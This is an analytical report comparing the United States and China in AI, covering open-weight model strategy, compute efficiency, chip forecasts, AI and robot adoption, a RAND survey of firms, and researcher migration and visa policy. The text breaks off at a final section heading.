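Releasing open-weight models lets Chinese firms win users they lack the chips to serve. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers uses none of Alibaba's scarce chips. Some users later pay Alibaba for cloud services, and others report problems or adapt the model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best adapted versions often match or beat the official releases, so developers get improvements without paying for them.

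The strategy has attracted many users. Qwen has 942 million downloads, according to SAN, more than twice as many as the next eight competitors combined. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share rose from around 20 percent in June 2025 to 48 percent a year later, according to Bloomberg figures in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*. Both measures favor open-weight models, since one automated system can download a model thousands of times and OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market.

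Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The two American labs' revenue is running at $118 billion a year, which would put the six Chinese firms at about $12 billion in total. The Chinese share is probably a little higher than 10 percent because the American total is partly inflated by accounting. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own cut, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*.

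When a Chinese firm releases an open-weight model, Fireworks or another hosting company can usually run it and keep what customers pay. In China, firms attract customers with free or very cheap models and earn money from cloud platforms, project contracts and the compute that customers use, according to Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money*. This works better for Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, than for a startup with only a model to sell.

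Labs that charge low prices are still expensive to run. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that compute was the largest expense at Anthropic and at two Chinese startups, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that all three spent two to three times their revenue. MiniMax and Z.ai did not expect to make a profit in the foreseeable future. Anthropic has since come close to breaking even by selling far more at high prices.

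Developers who use Chinese models may not stay with them. Meta's Llama models were the standard among open-weight models until Qwen overtook them, and a developer who switched from Llama to Qwen can switch again. American companies may also be reluctant to admit that they use Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies use Chinese models in published work. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal caution hides commercial use. Patent delays may explain part of the gap, since applications usually become public after 18 months and many of the most popular Chinese models are newer than that.

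### Whether low cost can beat scale

The best argument for the Chinese approach is that most work doesn't need the best model. DeepSeek's V4 Flash activates 13 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as V4 Pro. It matches V4 Pro on several tests of agents and comes close in reasoning when given more tokens, but falls behind on complex tasks. Customers can therefore use the cheaper model for customer service and routine office work, but difficult programming and scientific research will probably go to whichever company has the most capable model.

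Chinese firms publish their methods, which is a weakness in a race at the frontier because rivals can adopt them. South Korean developers have done so. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a design choice based partly on Moonshot AI's published results, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that mixes linear and ordinary attention. American labs use such methods too. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) lists the design of OpenAI's small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, which is also a mixture of experts.

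| Model | Country | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 284 billion | 13 billion | 5% |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 688 billion | 33 billion | 5% |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | China | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% |
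| GPT-OSS-20B | United States | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |

Suppose American firms have seven units of compute and Chinese firms have one. If only Chinese firms use a method that doubles what each unit can do, the gap narrows to 7 against 2. Once American firms adopt it too, the gap becomes 14 against 2, which is seven to one again. To catch up through efficiency alone, Chinese firms would need methods seven times better than the best American ones and would have to keep them secret. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about how they build their best models than Chinese firms do, so American firms can copy Chinese advances more easily than Chinese firms can copy theirs.

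Distillation can bring a model close to a stronger one, but it can't replace the research that produced the stronger one. It also depends on access to the stronger model's answers, and American labs now share information to detect unauthorized collection. If those labs kept their best models for internal use, Chinese labs couldn't distill them until their public release.

Efficiency also doesn't remove the need for chips. By the estimate above, V4 Pro's final training run would use a tiny part of China's compute, so a shortage hurts other work more. Labs run many experiments before settling on a design, popular models take more compute to serve, and AI agents that do research run for hours at a time. If models are equally efficient, a country with seven times the compute can run seven times as many agents.

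Chinese labs also lose time on domestic chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. An older report, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, found that DeepSeek also served most of its users' requests on Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the problems with Chinese chips to hardware and to software that is unstable and poorly documented.

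The controls have also encouraged China to replace American technology. Chan told Congress that they slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the long run, because labs that can't rely on Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers improve. Huawei's revenue from AI chips grew from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. By 2014, China had already set out to lead the world in chips by 2030, so the controls accelerated an existing policy. But they also kept Chinese factories from getting the machines that would make that policy much easier to carry out.

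Jin and colleagues found that developers in China turned to open-source AI software after American policy changes. Around those changes, they made an extra 0.143 copies a week of the average Chinese language-model project, while developers in the United States made an extra 0.012 of the average American one. Chinese researchers also began to put more emphasis on efficiency after the 2022 controls. Scarcity may explain the change, but ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls and would have increased interest in both open-source AI and efficiency anyway. The differences around later controls are better evidence, though other AI news may have contributed to them.

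Greater self-reliance has not yet made China less vulnerable than the United States. Epoch AI traced how chips pass through each economy and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of chips of all kinds.

### When Chinese chips could catch up

Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. SAN reports that Justin Lin, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, put the chance that China would overtake the United States in AI within three to five years below 20 percent and called even 20 percent "very optimistic". Futurum gives the most hopeful dates.

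| Source | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Futurum | Chinese AI chips break free in 2027 or 2028 | China's older machines keep improving its chips |
| Epoch AI | Huawei makes about 1% of Nvidia's compute output in 2028 | Only Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Epoch AI | Huawei makes about 11% of Nvidia's compute output in 2028 | Smugglers bring in ten times as much memory as China supplies |
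| Epoch AI | Huawei's 2030 output reaches 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | China's production of this memory grows 18-fold in four years |
| Wang | At least another decade to come close | None stated |

Futurum's forecast is easier to reconcile with the others if breaking free means China no longer depends on foreign suppliers. A country can make all its own chips and still have fewer and worse ones than its rival. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 is lower than Huawei's current share because Huawei will have used up its foreign memory by then, and Nvidia's chips will have improved.

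Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. This is consistent with Wang's estimate of a decade, because a constant lag means Huawei isn't catching up. Huawei would reach the level of Nvidia's 2024 chips around the end of 2028, when Nvidia expects to be selling a new generation. Huawei could catch up sooner by stacking layers of circuits in its AI chips, which it plans to do from 2030, though Nvidia plans to start in 2028. Extreme ultraviolet machines could also help. Chan mentions a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory, but thinks commercial use is probably years away.

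These estimates cover only Huawei and Nvidia. Adding other Chinese chipmakers would raise the Chinese total, and adding the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves would raise the American one. The forecasts also depend heavily on memory production, which is hard to predict from outside China. But to match Nvidia this decade, Huawei would have to do many times better than Epoch AI's most favorable case.

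China could have enough chips for many purposes long before then. In that favorable case, Huawei alone would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, six to nine times as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025. Those chips could run many factory systems and chatbots, especially if models keep getting cheaper to run. They would do less to help a Chinese lab overtake an American one that had added far more compute.

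## Where AI is put to use

Most work doesn't need the best AI model, so a country with fewer chips and slightly weaker models could gain more from AI than its rival if its people and companies used it more widely. Many analysts who think China is better placed expect this to happen. Whether China already uses AI more than the United States depends on how use is measured.

### Why use could matter more than invention

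Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case that spreading a general-purpose technology, one useful in almost every industry, matters more than inventing it. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that such a technology has its effect only when it reaches its potential users, who in the case of electricity were in nearly every sector. A country that invents the generator may gain little more than a profitable electrical industry unless it also wires its factories, which can raise output in all of them.

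Ding tests this on past industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because manufacturers in many American industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding links to the wider spread of computers through the American economy.

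CSIS argues that building AI into China's strongest industries could raise productivity substantially even if Chinese models and chips lag, and that early gains could help improve both. This fits Chan's testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and are not aiming for AGI.

In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argues that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. In a 2023 paper described by Lawfare, Ding found China much weaker at this than most accounts assume. Both judgments predate AI Plus and the boom in cheap Chinese models.

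Ding's argument also rests on only a few industrial revolutions, and AI may differ from electricity because it already helps to develop its successors. If that feedback became strong, a lead of a few months in invention could grow into a much longer one, and the leader's models could also do much of the work of adoption. Ding's argument is most convincing if AI improves steadily and rivals keep copying advances, as they have so far.

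### How many people and companies use AI

The most quoted surveys differ on which country is ahead. In 2024 a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes for the software company SAS found that 83 percent of Chinese organizations and 65 percent of American ones used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. A 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey found almost no difference between companies in the two regions. Microsoft's estimates of how many people use AI tools, reported in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), put the United States well ahead. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives the latest American figure.

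| Source | Date | Users | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes | 2024 | Organizations | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey | 2025 | Companies | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Microsoft | January to March 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 | no figure | 31.3% |

The SAS survey covered decision-makers who work on AI strategy or data analysis. Their employers are more likely than average to use AI, so the results don't describe ordinary companies in either country. An organization also counts as a user whether one team is trying out a chatbot or every department depends on AI. When Coleman Parkes asked which organizations had fully implemented generative AI, the United States moved ahead of China, with 24 percent to 19 percent.

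Microsoft bases its estimate on anonymized data from more than a billion Windows devices, adjusted to account for other devices. This method probably misses more AI use in China, where many people use AI mainly on their phones. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the data are thin for parts of China, and Microsoft counts only selected websites and apps. The estimate excludes AI inside office software or a company's own systems, which lowers the figures for both countries.

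China's official internet agency, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. That is about three and a half times the number Microsoft's share implies. CNNIC relies on surveys, so it is fairer to compare its figure with an American survey than with Microsoft's data. In the Annenberg survey, 79 percent of American adults had used AI at least once, a far higher share, but the two surveys are a year apart, and Chinese use was growing quickly.

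A larger share of people use AI in the United States, but China has more users in total. About 970 million people in China are between 15 and 64, compared with about 220 million in the United States. Applying Microsoft's 2025 usage shares to those populations gives roughly 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. The American share had risen to 31.3 percent by early 2026, or about 69 million people, but China would match that number with a share of only 7 percent.

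The number of AI users matters more to a company selling an AI app, because each extra user can bring in revenue and feedback, while the share of people using AI matters more for national productivity. Neither is enough to win the race. The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking at 70.1 percent, but few people expect it to overtake the United States or China. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* places the United States only 21st, although the country leads in inventing AI. China's 15.4 percent was close to the world average of 16.3 percent at the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the Stimson Center's view that China may be years ahead in deployment, at least for chatbots and similar tools.

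### Robots in factories

The case for a Chinese lead is stronger in factories. China's stock of industrial robots was 2,027,000 in 2024, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, reported by China Daily (2025). Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025) gives 393,700 for the United States. In 2025, China installed another 354,000 and the United States almost 38,500, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

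China also has many more factory workers. IFR (2026) reports 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in China, fewer than in the United States, which ranks eighth in the world. At China's density, its 2,027,000 robots imply about 122 million workers. American factories employ about 12.8 million people, which works out to roughly 308 robots per 10,000.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
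| Robots in factories, 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 |
| Manufacturing workers | about 122 million | about 12.8 million |
| Robots per 10,000 workers | 166 | about 308 |
| New robots, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 |
| New robots per 10,000 workers | 29 | 30 |

Older articles often rank China ahead of the United States, Germany and Japan in robot density, because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) used to report 470 robots per 10,000 factory workers in China. IFR's figure is now lower, although the number of robots did not fall. At the old density, two million robots would imply only about 43 million factory workers, so IFR must now count far more workers than before.

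China is probably automating faster than the United States, although the two appear to be moving at the same pace in the last row of the table. American factories installed 34,200 robots in 2024, but the country's stock grew by only about 11,500 (3 percent), so about two-thirds of the new machines replaced old ones. China bought most of its robots recently and has fewer to replace, so its robot density should rise faster.

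China is installing robots in industries where it already exports heavily. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics factories installed 96,400 in 2025, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700. Chinese suppliers made 55 percent of all robots installed. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that a protected home market and huge production capacity help Chinese firms cut costs and fund research, and that no single Western market can provide the same demand.

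Few of these robots are AI in the sense that a chatbot is. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, most robots in Chinese factories are fixed, single-purpose machines. A conventional welding robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed and can't adapt if a part arrives in the wrong position. A robot with a camera and a trained model could find the part and adjust. The number of robots is therefore a better measure of how ready a country's factories are for AI than of how much AI they use.

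China's new Five-Year Plan directs AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models help companies put AI into factories, logistics and robots, where it generates real-world data whose value may grow over time. Better data would improve the robots, which would then attract more buyers. But a robot that makes the same weld 10,000 times a day produces very repetitive data. The useful data would come from robots that do varied tasks and sometimes fail, and China has far fewer of those. Factories would also have to share their data, which companies competing on price have little reason to do.

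### Driverless taxis and humanoid robots

Driverless taxis run in far more Chinese cities than American ones, but counting cities exaggerates China's lead, because a city with a few dozen cars counts as much as one with thousands. Alphabet's Waymo reported more than 14 million trips in 2025. Baidu's Apollo Go reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of that year, a rate of about 12 million a year. Other Chinese companies also run driverless taxis, so the two countries' totals were probably close, and Chinese regulators had opened more places where the services could grow.

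China's lead in humanoid robots is much larger. MERICS reports that Chinese companies made 12,800 of them in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total. Many went to training centers and research labs, and some to logistics companies and factories. Chinese companies made 556,000 industrial robots that year, over 40 times the number of humanoids.

A humanoid robot in a Chinese factory is still only about half as efficient as a person, so it would have to run for 16 hours a day to do the work of one eight-hour shift. At that rate, all 12,800 robots would replace about one in every 9,500 of China's manufacturing workers. For now, they are useful mostly for what manufacturers learn by building them. That experience would matter a great deal if better AI models made the same bodies useful. This possibility is the main reason to take China's lead seriously, since its firms already have the parts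 suppliers and production lines.

### What each country's AI companies build

RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China* (August 17, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of the two countries' AI companies. Most claims about the two industries rest on a few famous developers and on government plans, according to its opening chapter (which appears in Zhou (2026), *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). Some observers feared that the United States was relying entirely on transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, while China tried other designs and moved ahead in robots.

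According to Huxiu's *美智库* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation, the researchers collected 26,629 candidates from career records, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept for-profit firms based in the United States or China that develop AI themselves, and dropped those that only install other firms' models or supply computing power. This left 743 American and 438 Chinese companies. Language models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched for information on each one. People independently checked 25 companies, and the researchers kept only characteristics on which people and models agreed more than 90 percent of the time.

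The check covered only 25 companies, so if people and models agreed on 23 of them, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between about 74 and 99 percent. The searches also relied mainly on English-language sources, according to Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the report. RAND therefore probably missed more in China, particularly inside state-owned companies.

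American and Chinese AI companies develop similar kinds of models. In each country, about 19 percent of the companies develop foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes, and about 10 percent sell access to a model. Most sell finished applications, about 90 percent in the United States and 75 percent in China. Transformers are the most common design in both countries, used by 28 percent of American firms and 27 percent of Chinese ones.

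This last similarity is less certain than it looks, because RAND could not identify the design used by 56 percent of the American companies and 68 percent of the Chinese ones. If the 28 and 27 percent figures are shares of all companies, then among firms whose design is known, transformers account for 64 percent in the United States and 84 percent in China. Companies that publish technical details may not be typical, but these figures don't support the fear that Chinese firms are moving away from transformers.

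The countries differ more in what their companies build and whom they serve. The table shows approximate numbers of companies, calculated from RAND's percentages. A company can appear in several rows.

| Field or product | Chinese firms | American firms |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 30%, about 131 | 15%, about 111 |
| Transport | 26%, about 114 | 15%, about 111 |
| Energy | 12%, about 53 | 6%, about 45 |
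| Health and life sciences | 17%, about 74 | 28%, about 208 |
| Cybersecurity | 3%, about 13 | 7%, about 52 |
| Software only | 26%, about 114 | 61%, about 453 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 14%, about 61 | 7%, about 52 |
| Wheeled or legged ground robots | 24%, about 105 | 16%, about 119 |
| Humanoid robots | 12%, about 53 | 2%, about 15 |

The United States has nearly as many companies as China in manufacturing, transport and self-driving vehicles, and slightly more in ground robots, although the percentages suggest that China dominates physical AI. China has a wide lead only in humanoids. RAND treats the Chinese counts as minimums, so the real numbers are probably higher. The counts also don't reflect company size, so BYD, which trains its own driving models, counts the same as a ten-person startup.

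Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, is equally common in both countries, at 19 percent. American companies mostly use it to make language models give answers that people prefer, while Chinese companies mostly use it to control robots and vehicles. The Chinese commentary attributes this difference to what each economy needs most. Doctors' time is expensive in the United States, so companies try to save it, while China has more to gain from better production lines and power grids. According to the commentary, state planning is probably not the main cause, since Beijing also promotes designs modeled on the brain and Chinese firms don't seem to use them more often than American firms do. This is weak evidence about the effect of planning because so many designs are unknown.

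Ownership may help Chinese companies put AI to use. About 57 percent of the Chinese developers belong to a diversified group, compared with 29 percent of the American ones, and 16 percent build AI only for internal use, compared with 10 percent. An AI team inside a carmaker or power company already has a customer and can learn directly from the company's machines. But a system used only within one group does little for the rest of the economy, and Ding considers AI's spread across the economy decisive. An American startup has to find outside customers, and if it succeeds, it can sell the same software to many companies.

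None of this directly measures deployment. RAND's data leave out a hospital that uses AI every day unless it belongs to a company that develops AI. RAND's conclusion also depends on whether stronger AI turns out to require learning from the physical world. If it does, China's wider range of robot companies gives it a hedge that the United States lacks. If it doesn't, China will have spent heavily on that hedge.

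### Whether AI has made either country more productive

The best measurements of AI's effect on productivity cover particular jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as a large software company gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced gained most, and the best gained little. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, so an American company's use of AI can raise productivity outside the United States.

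In a late 2024 survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, American workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their working hours. That came to 1.4 percent of all hours when workers who didn't use AI are included. These are workers' own estimates from before the recent coding agents, and a saved hour raises output only if the worker does something useful with it.

The case for China rests more on expectations than on measurements like these. CSIS expects AI to bring gains in industry but does not show that it has done so. Robots have helped Chinese factories produce more with fewer people, but most of those robots don't use modern AI. Price wars may also hide some of the benefit. If every carmaker adopts the same robots and then cuts its prices, customers in China and abroad gain, while the companies' profits may fall.

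How much AI adds to each economy depends partly on which sectors it improves. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's, while services make up about 57 percent in China and 80 percent in the United States. If AI raised productivity in manufacturing by 5 percent, China's economy would grow by about 1.25 percent and America's by 0.5 percent. The same improvement in services would add about 2.9 percent in China and 4 percent in the United States. Even China would therefore gain more from services than from manufacturing. However, much service work, such as nursing and cooking, is physical and hard to automate.

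### American software and Chinese machines

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (May 2026) describes the rivalry as a test of each country's economic model, with the United States strong in services and software and China in manufacturing. American companies are well placed to adopt office AI. They are used to paying for software, and they do much more of their computing in the cloud than Chinese companies, so they can often add an AI tool without buying servers.

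Coding agents, which write and test programs, can spread quickly because a lab can offer a new model to every customer on the day of its release, and programmers can run tests to check the results. AI spreads more slowly in factories, which may have to stop a production line, fit sensors and retrain staff. But a lead there may last longer, because competitors can't download a factory's experience.

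China has other advantages in consumer apps and public services. Its largest apps already combine messaging, shopping and payments, so an AI assistant inside one can order a meal and pay for it. Government bodies run most large hospitals and can introduce a system across them without waiting for each one to decide. The Chinese public is also more comfortable than the American public with AI in medical diagnosis. But the state's targets for AI adoption reward officials for reporting use, whether or not it helps anyone.

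Surveys of AI use rarely measure how much work AI does for each user. A larger share of employees in China than in North America report using AI regularly at work, but that doesn't show which workforce saves more time. A country where 80 percent of workers each saved 1 percent of their hours would save 0.8 percent of all working hours, while one where 50 percent of workers each saved 5 percent would save 2.5 percent.

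The history of electricity gives a reason to expect that some adopters will use AI much more deeply than others. Many early factories replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the same belts and shafts, and gained little. Output rose much faster once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. A survey of whether factories used electricity would have counted both kinds of factory as users.

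Spending is a rough measure of how deeply companies use AI, since they seldom keep paying for tools that don't help them. The United States is far ahead on this measure, with OpenAI and Anthropic taking in much more AI revenue than China's leading firms. But revenue includes sales abroad, and it understates how much AI Chinese companies use, because a factory can run a free copy of Qwen on its own servers without paying Alibaba anything.

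## Who trains and keeps the researchers

AI depends on a fairly small number of researchers, who can move between countries. Many of the leading researchers in both the United States and China earned their first degree in China. For years, such graduates usually went on to a doctorate and a job in the United States, so China paid for their early training while American labs and universities got most of the benefit. Fewer people now make that move, although most of those who made it before 2019 have stayed in the United States.

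### First degrees

The Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker, the source of the best-known counts, sampled authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated the country of each author's first degree as their country of origin. In 2019, 29 percent of these authors had earned their first degree in China and 20 percent in the United States. By 2022, China's share was nearly half.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, report that 56 percent of the Chinese graduates were at American institutions in 2019 and 37 percent were at Chinese ones. Chinese graduates made up 27 percent of all authors at American institutions, and people with American first degrees made up 31 percent. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, calls this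 American ability to attract strong foreign researchers a "capture effect" and argues that restricting academic ties with China could weaken the American supply of talent more than it harms China.

Between 2019 and 2022, Chinese institutions' share of all authors rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Most of China's gain probably came from training many more researchers and keeping nearly all of the extra ones, rather than from drawing researchers home. Authors with first degrees from China rose from 29 percent of the total to nearly half, taken here as 47 percent. If everyone at a Chinese institution took a first degree in China, Chinese graduates working elsewhere were 18 percent of all authors in 2019 (29 minus 11) and 19 percent in 2022 (47 minus 28). These figures predate ChatGPT, and China's AI industry has become a much more attractive employer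 since then.

### Doctorates

The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen for six years in a row. Huxiu puts it at 254,458 for the 2025–26 academic year, 31.7 percent below the peak, based on the Institute of International Education's yearly Open Doors count. The number of undergraduates has halved. The loss in the subjects that matter most for AI is probably smaller, because mathematics and computer science have grown to 23.3 percent of Chinese students, about 59,000 people, while business has shrunk from 29 to 10.7 percent.

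The United States still hosts 1.1 million foreign students, according to IIE's November 2026 release, but graduate study is shrinking quickly. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that foreign graduate students fell by 13 percent in 2025–26, to about 423,000. Foreign graduate enrollment dropped another 15 percent at the more than 800 universities that answered an early survey for autumn 2026. If those universities are typical, the United States has lost about a quarter of its foreign graduate students in two years. UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reports that the same survey found 15 percent fewer new foreign students at all levels.

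These totals cover every subject and include many master's students who pay their own fees. Doctoral students in AI more often live on research grants, so cuts to research funding could affect them more than tuition does. Congress spared most of the National Science Foundation's budget, but Fanta Aw, head of the international education association NAFSA, says students still worry about research funding. Aw also says they have more alternatives than they did ten years ago, and some are choosing China.

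Foreign doctoral students also face uncertainty about how long they can stay. They can currently stay for as long as they keep studying, but in July 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule limiting them and other foreign students to a fixed stay of at most four years. Many American doctorates take five years or more, so many students would have had to ask the government for extra time to finish. A federal court blocked the rule on September 14, before it took effect, and the lawsuit continues.

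China depends less on American doctorates than it used to. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (Hoover Institution, 2026) studied the 356 people named on DeepSeek's seven main technical papers and found career records for 271. Of these, 145, or 53.5 percent, had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions.

The true share is between 41 percent, if none of the other 85 authors had purely Chinese careers, and 65 percent, if all of them did. Either way, a lab that has come within months of the American frontier drew a large part of its staff from people who had never left China.

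DeepSeek's core team looks more international than its authors as a whole. Only ten of the 31 people named on all seven papers have purely Chinese records. Of all the authors, 80 have had some American affiliation, and they average 4,108 citations. The median for all authors is 681, though a few highly cited people can raise an average a lot. American training still seems to matter at the top of the company, even if China can fill most other posts itself.

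### First jobs and visas

Foreign graduates of American universities often start work through Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work in their field for a year, or up to three years if they studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 336,000 people were using it in 2025–26, 14 percent more than a year earlier, but the autumn survey found a 6 percent drop.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first OPT application and $30,000 for an extension. A university would then pay $100,000 for a graduate to work elsewhere for three years, and few would do so. In the autumn survey, 95 percent of institutions said that students would probably consider other countries if the government limited OPT. Institutions have a financial interest in saying this because they rely on foreign students' fees,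 but the proposed charge is large enough to make their answer believable.

To stay longer, most graduates need an H-1B visa, which an employer sponsors for three years and can usually renew once. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers. The courts have been reversing each other on it ever since:

- On June 8, 2026, a federal judge blocked the fee. By June 12 the court of appeals had let the government collect it again while the judges considered the case, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026).
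- On July 24 the appeals court ended that pause, because it thought the administration was unlikely to win, as JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) reports.
- In a separate lawsuit, another judge ruled that the president did have the power to impose the fee. The employment law firm Littler notes that this case is on appeal too.
- On September 18 Trump renewed the order until September 21, 2027, even though the government could not collect the fee at the time. Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, adds that the administration brought in other restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners at the same time.

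Even if the government wins, the fee would matter little to the richest labs. Spread over a three-year visa, it comes to about $33,000 a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days. A university hiring a junior researcher, or a startup with little money, would find the fee much harder to pay, so the damage would fall mostly on the places that train the next generation.

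China has been trying to attract the same people. Since at least 2008, when the Thousand Talents Plan began offering money for salaries and laboratories, it has run programs to bring Chinese scientists back from abroad. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which young foreign science and technology graduates can apply for without a job offer. The K visa doesn't help recruit the largest group of foreign AI researchers in the United States, who are Chinese citizens and don't need a visa to go home. China's labs probably attract them more than any official program does, because they can now do leading research there in their own language.

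### Staying or returning

Sheehan and Zhuang tested whether Chinese researchers in America were going home. Of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, drawn from 175 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers, 100 had a first degree from China and were working or studying at American institutions that year. When Sheehan and Zhuang checked in 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

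With a sample of 100, the true share of researchers returning to China could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 percent because of sampling error alone. Even 17 percent is low for a period that included the pandemic, visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists. The study may slightly overstate how many researchers stayed in the United States, because it assigns companies to the country where they have their headquarters. Someone who works for Microsoft in Beijing could therefore count as having stayed at an American institution.

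| Source | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Chinese citizens who finished American AI doctorates, through 2018 | About 90% stayed at least five years |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese graduates at American institutions in 2019 | 87% still at American institutions in 2025, 10% at Chinese ones |
| Hoover Institution | DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries | 70.3% ended up in China |
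| Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors outside China | Net gain to the United States of 325 in 2022 and 26 in 2025 |

The Hoover figure seems to contradict the two above it, and Johnston and Zegart conclude from it that American institutions train researchers who leave. But everyone in their study had worked on a paper for a Chinese company, so a Chinese researcher who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google would not appear in it. The 70 percent is therefore not an estimate of the share of American-trained researchers who go home. The study also found that length of stay in the United States did not predict who returned, but that finding has the same selection problem, and only 13 people in the study had spent five years or more there.

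The ten researchers in the Carnegie study who returned to China have had an unusually large effect. Two founded companies, two took leading jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the best open-weight model. Even a low rate of return can therefore hurt the United States if the few who leave are the ones most able to build a rival lab.

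Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year, but the underlying chapter measures net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These seem to be monthly averages, which would mean the country still gained about 312 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 in 2022. That gain is very small next to the 220,520 AI authors and inventors already in the country, but it is not yet a net loss.

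That collapse probably has little to do with China, because the company that supplied the data identifies AI talent only outside China. For the same reason, the data can't support Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. They show only that it has over four times as much as India, the next country on the list. The data may also miss some recent moves, because a researcher who changes jobs can take a year or more to publish from the new address.

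### What conference papers miss

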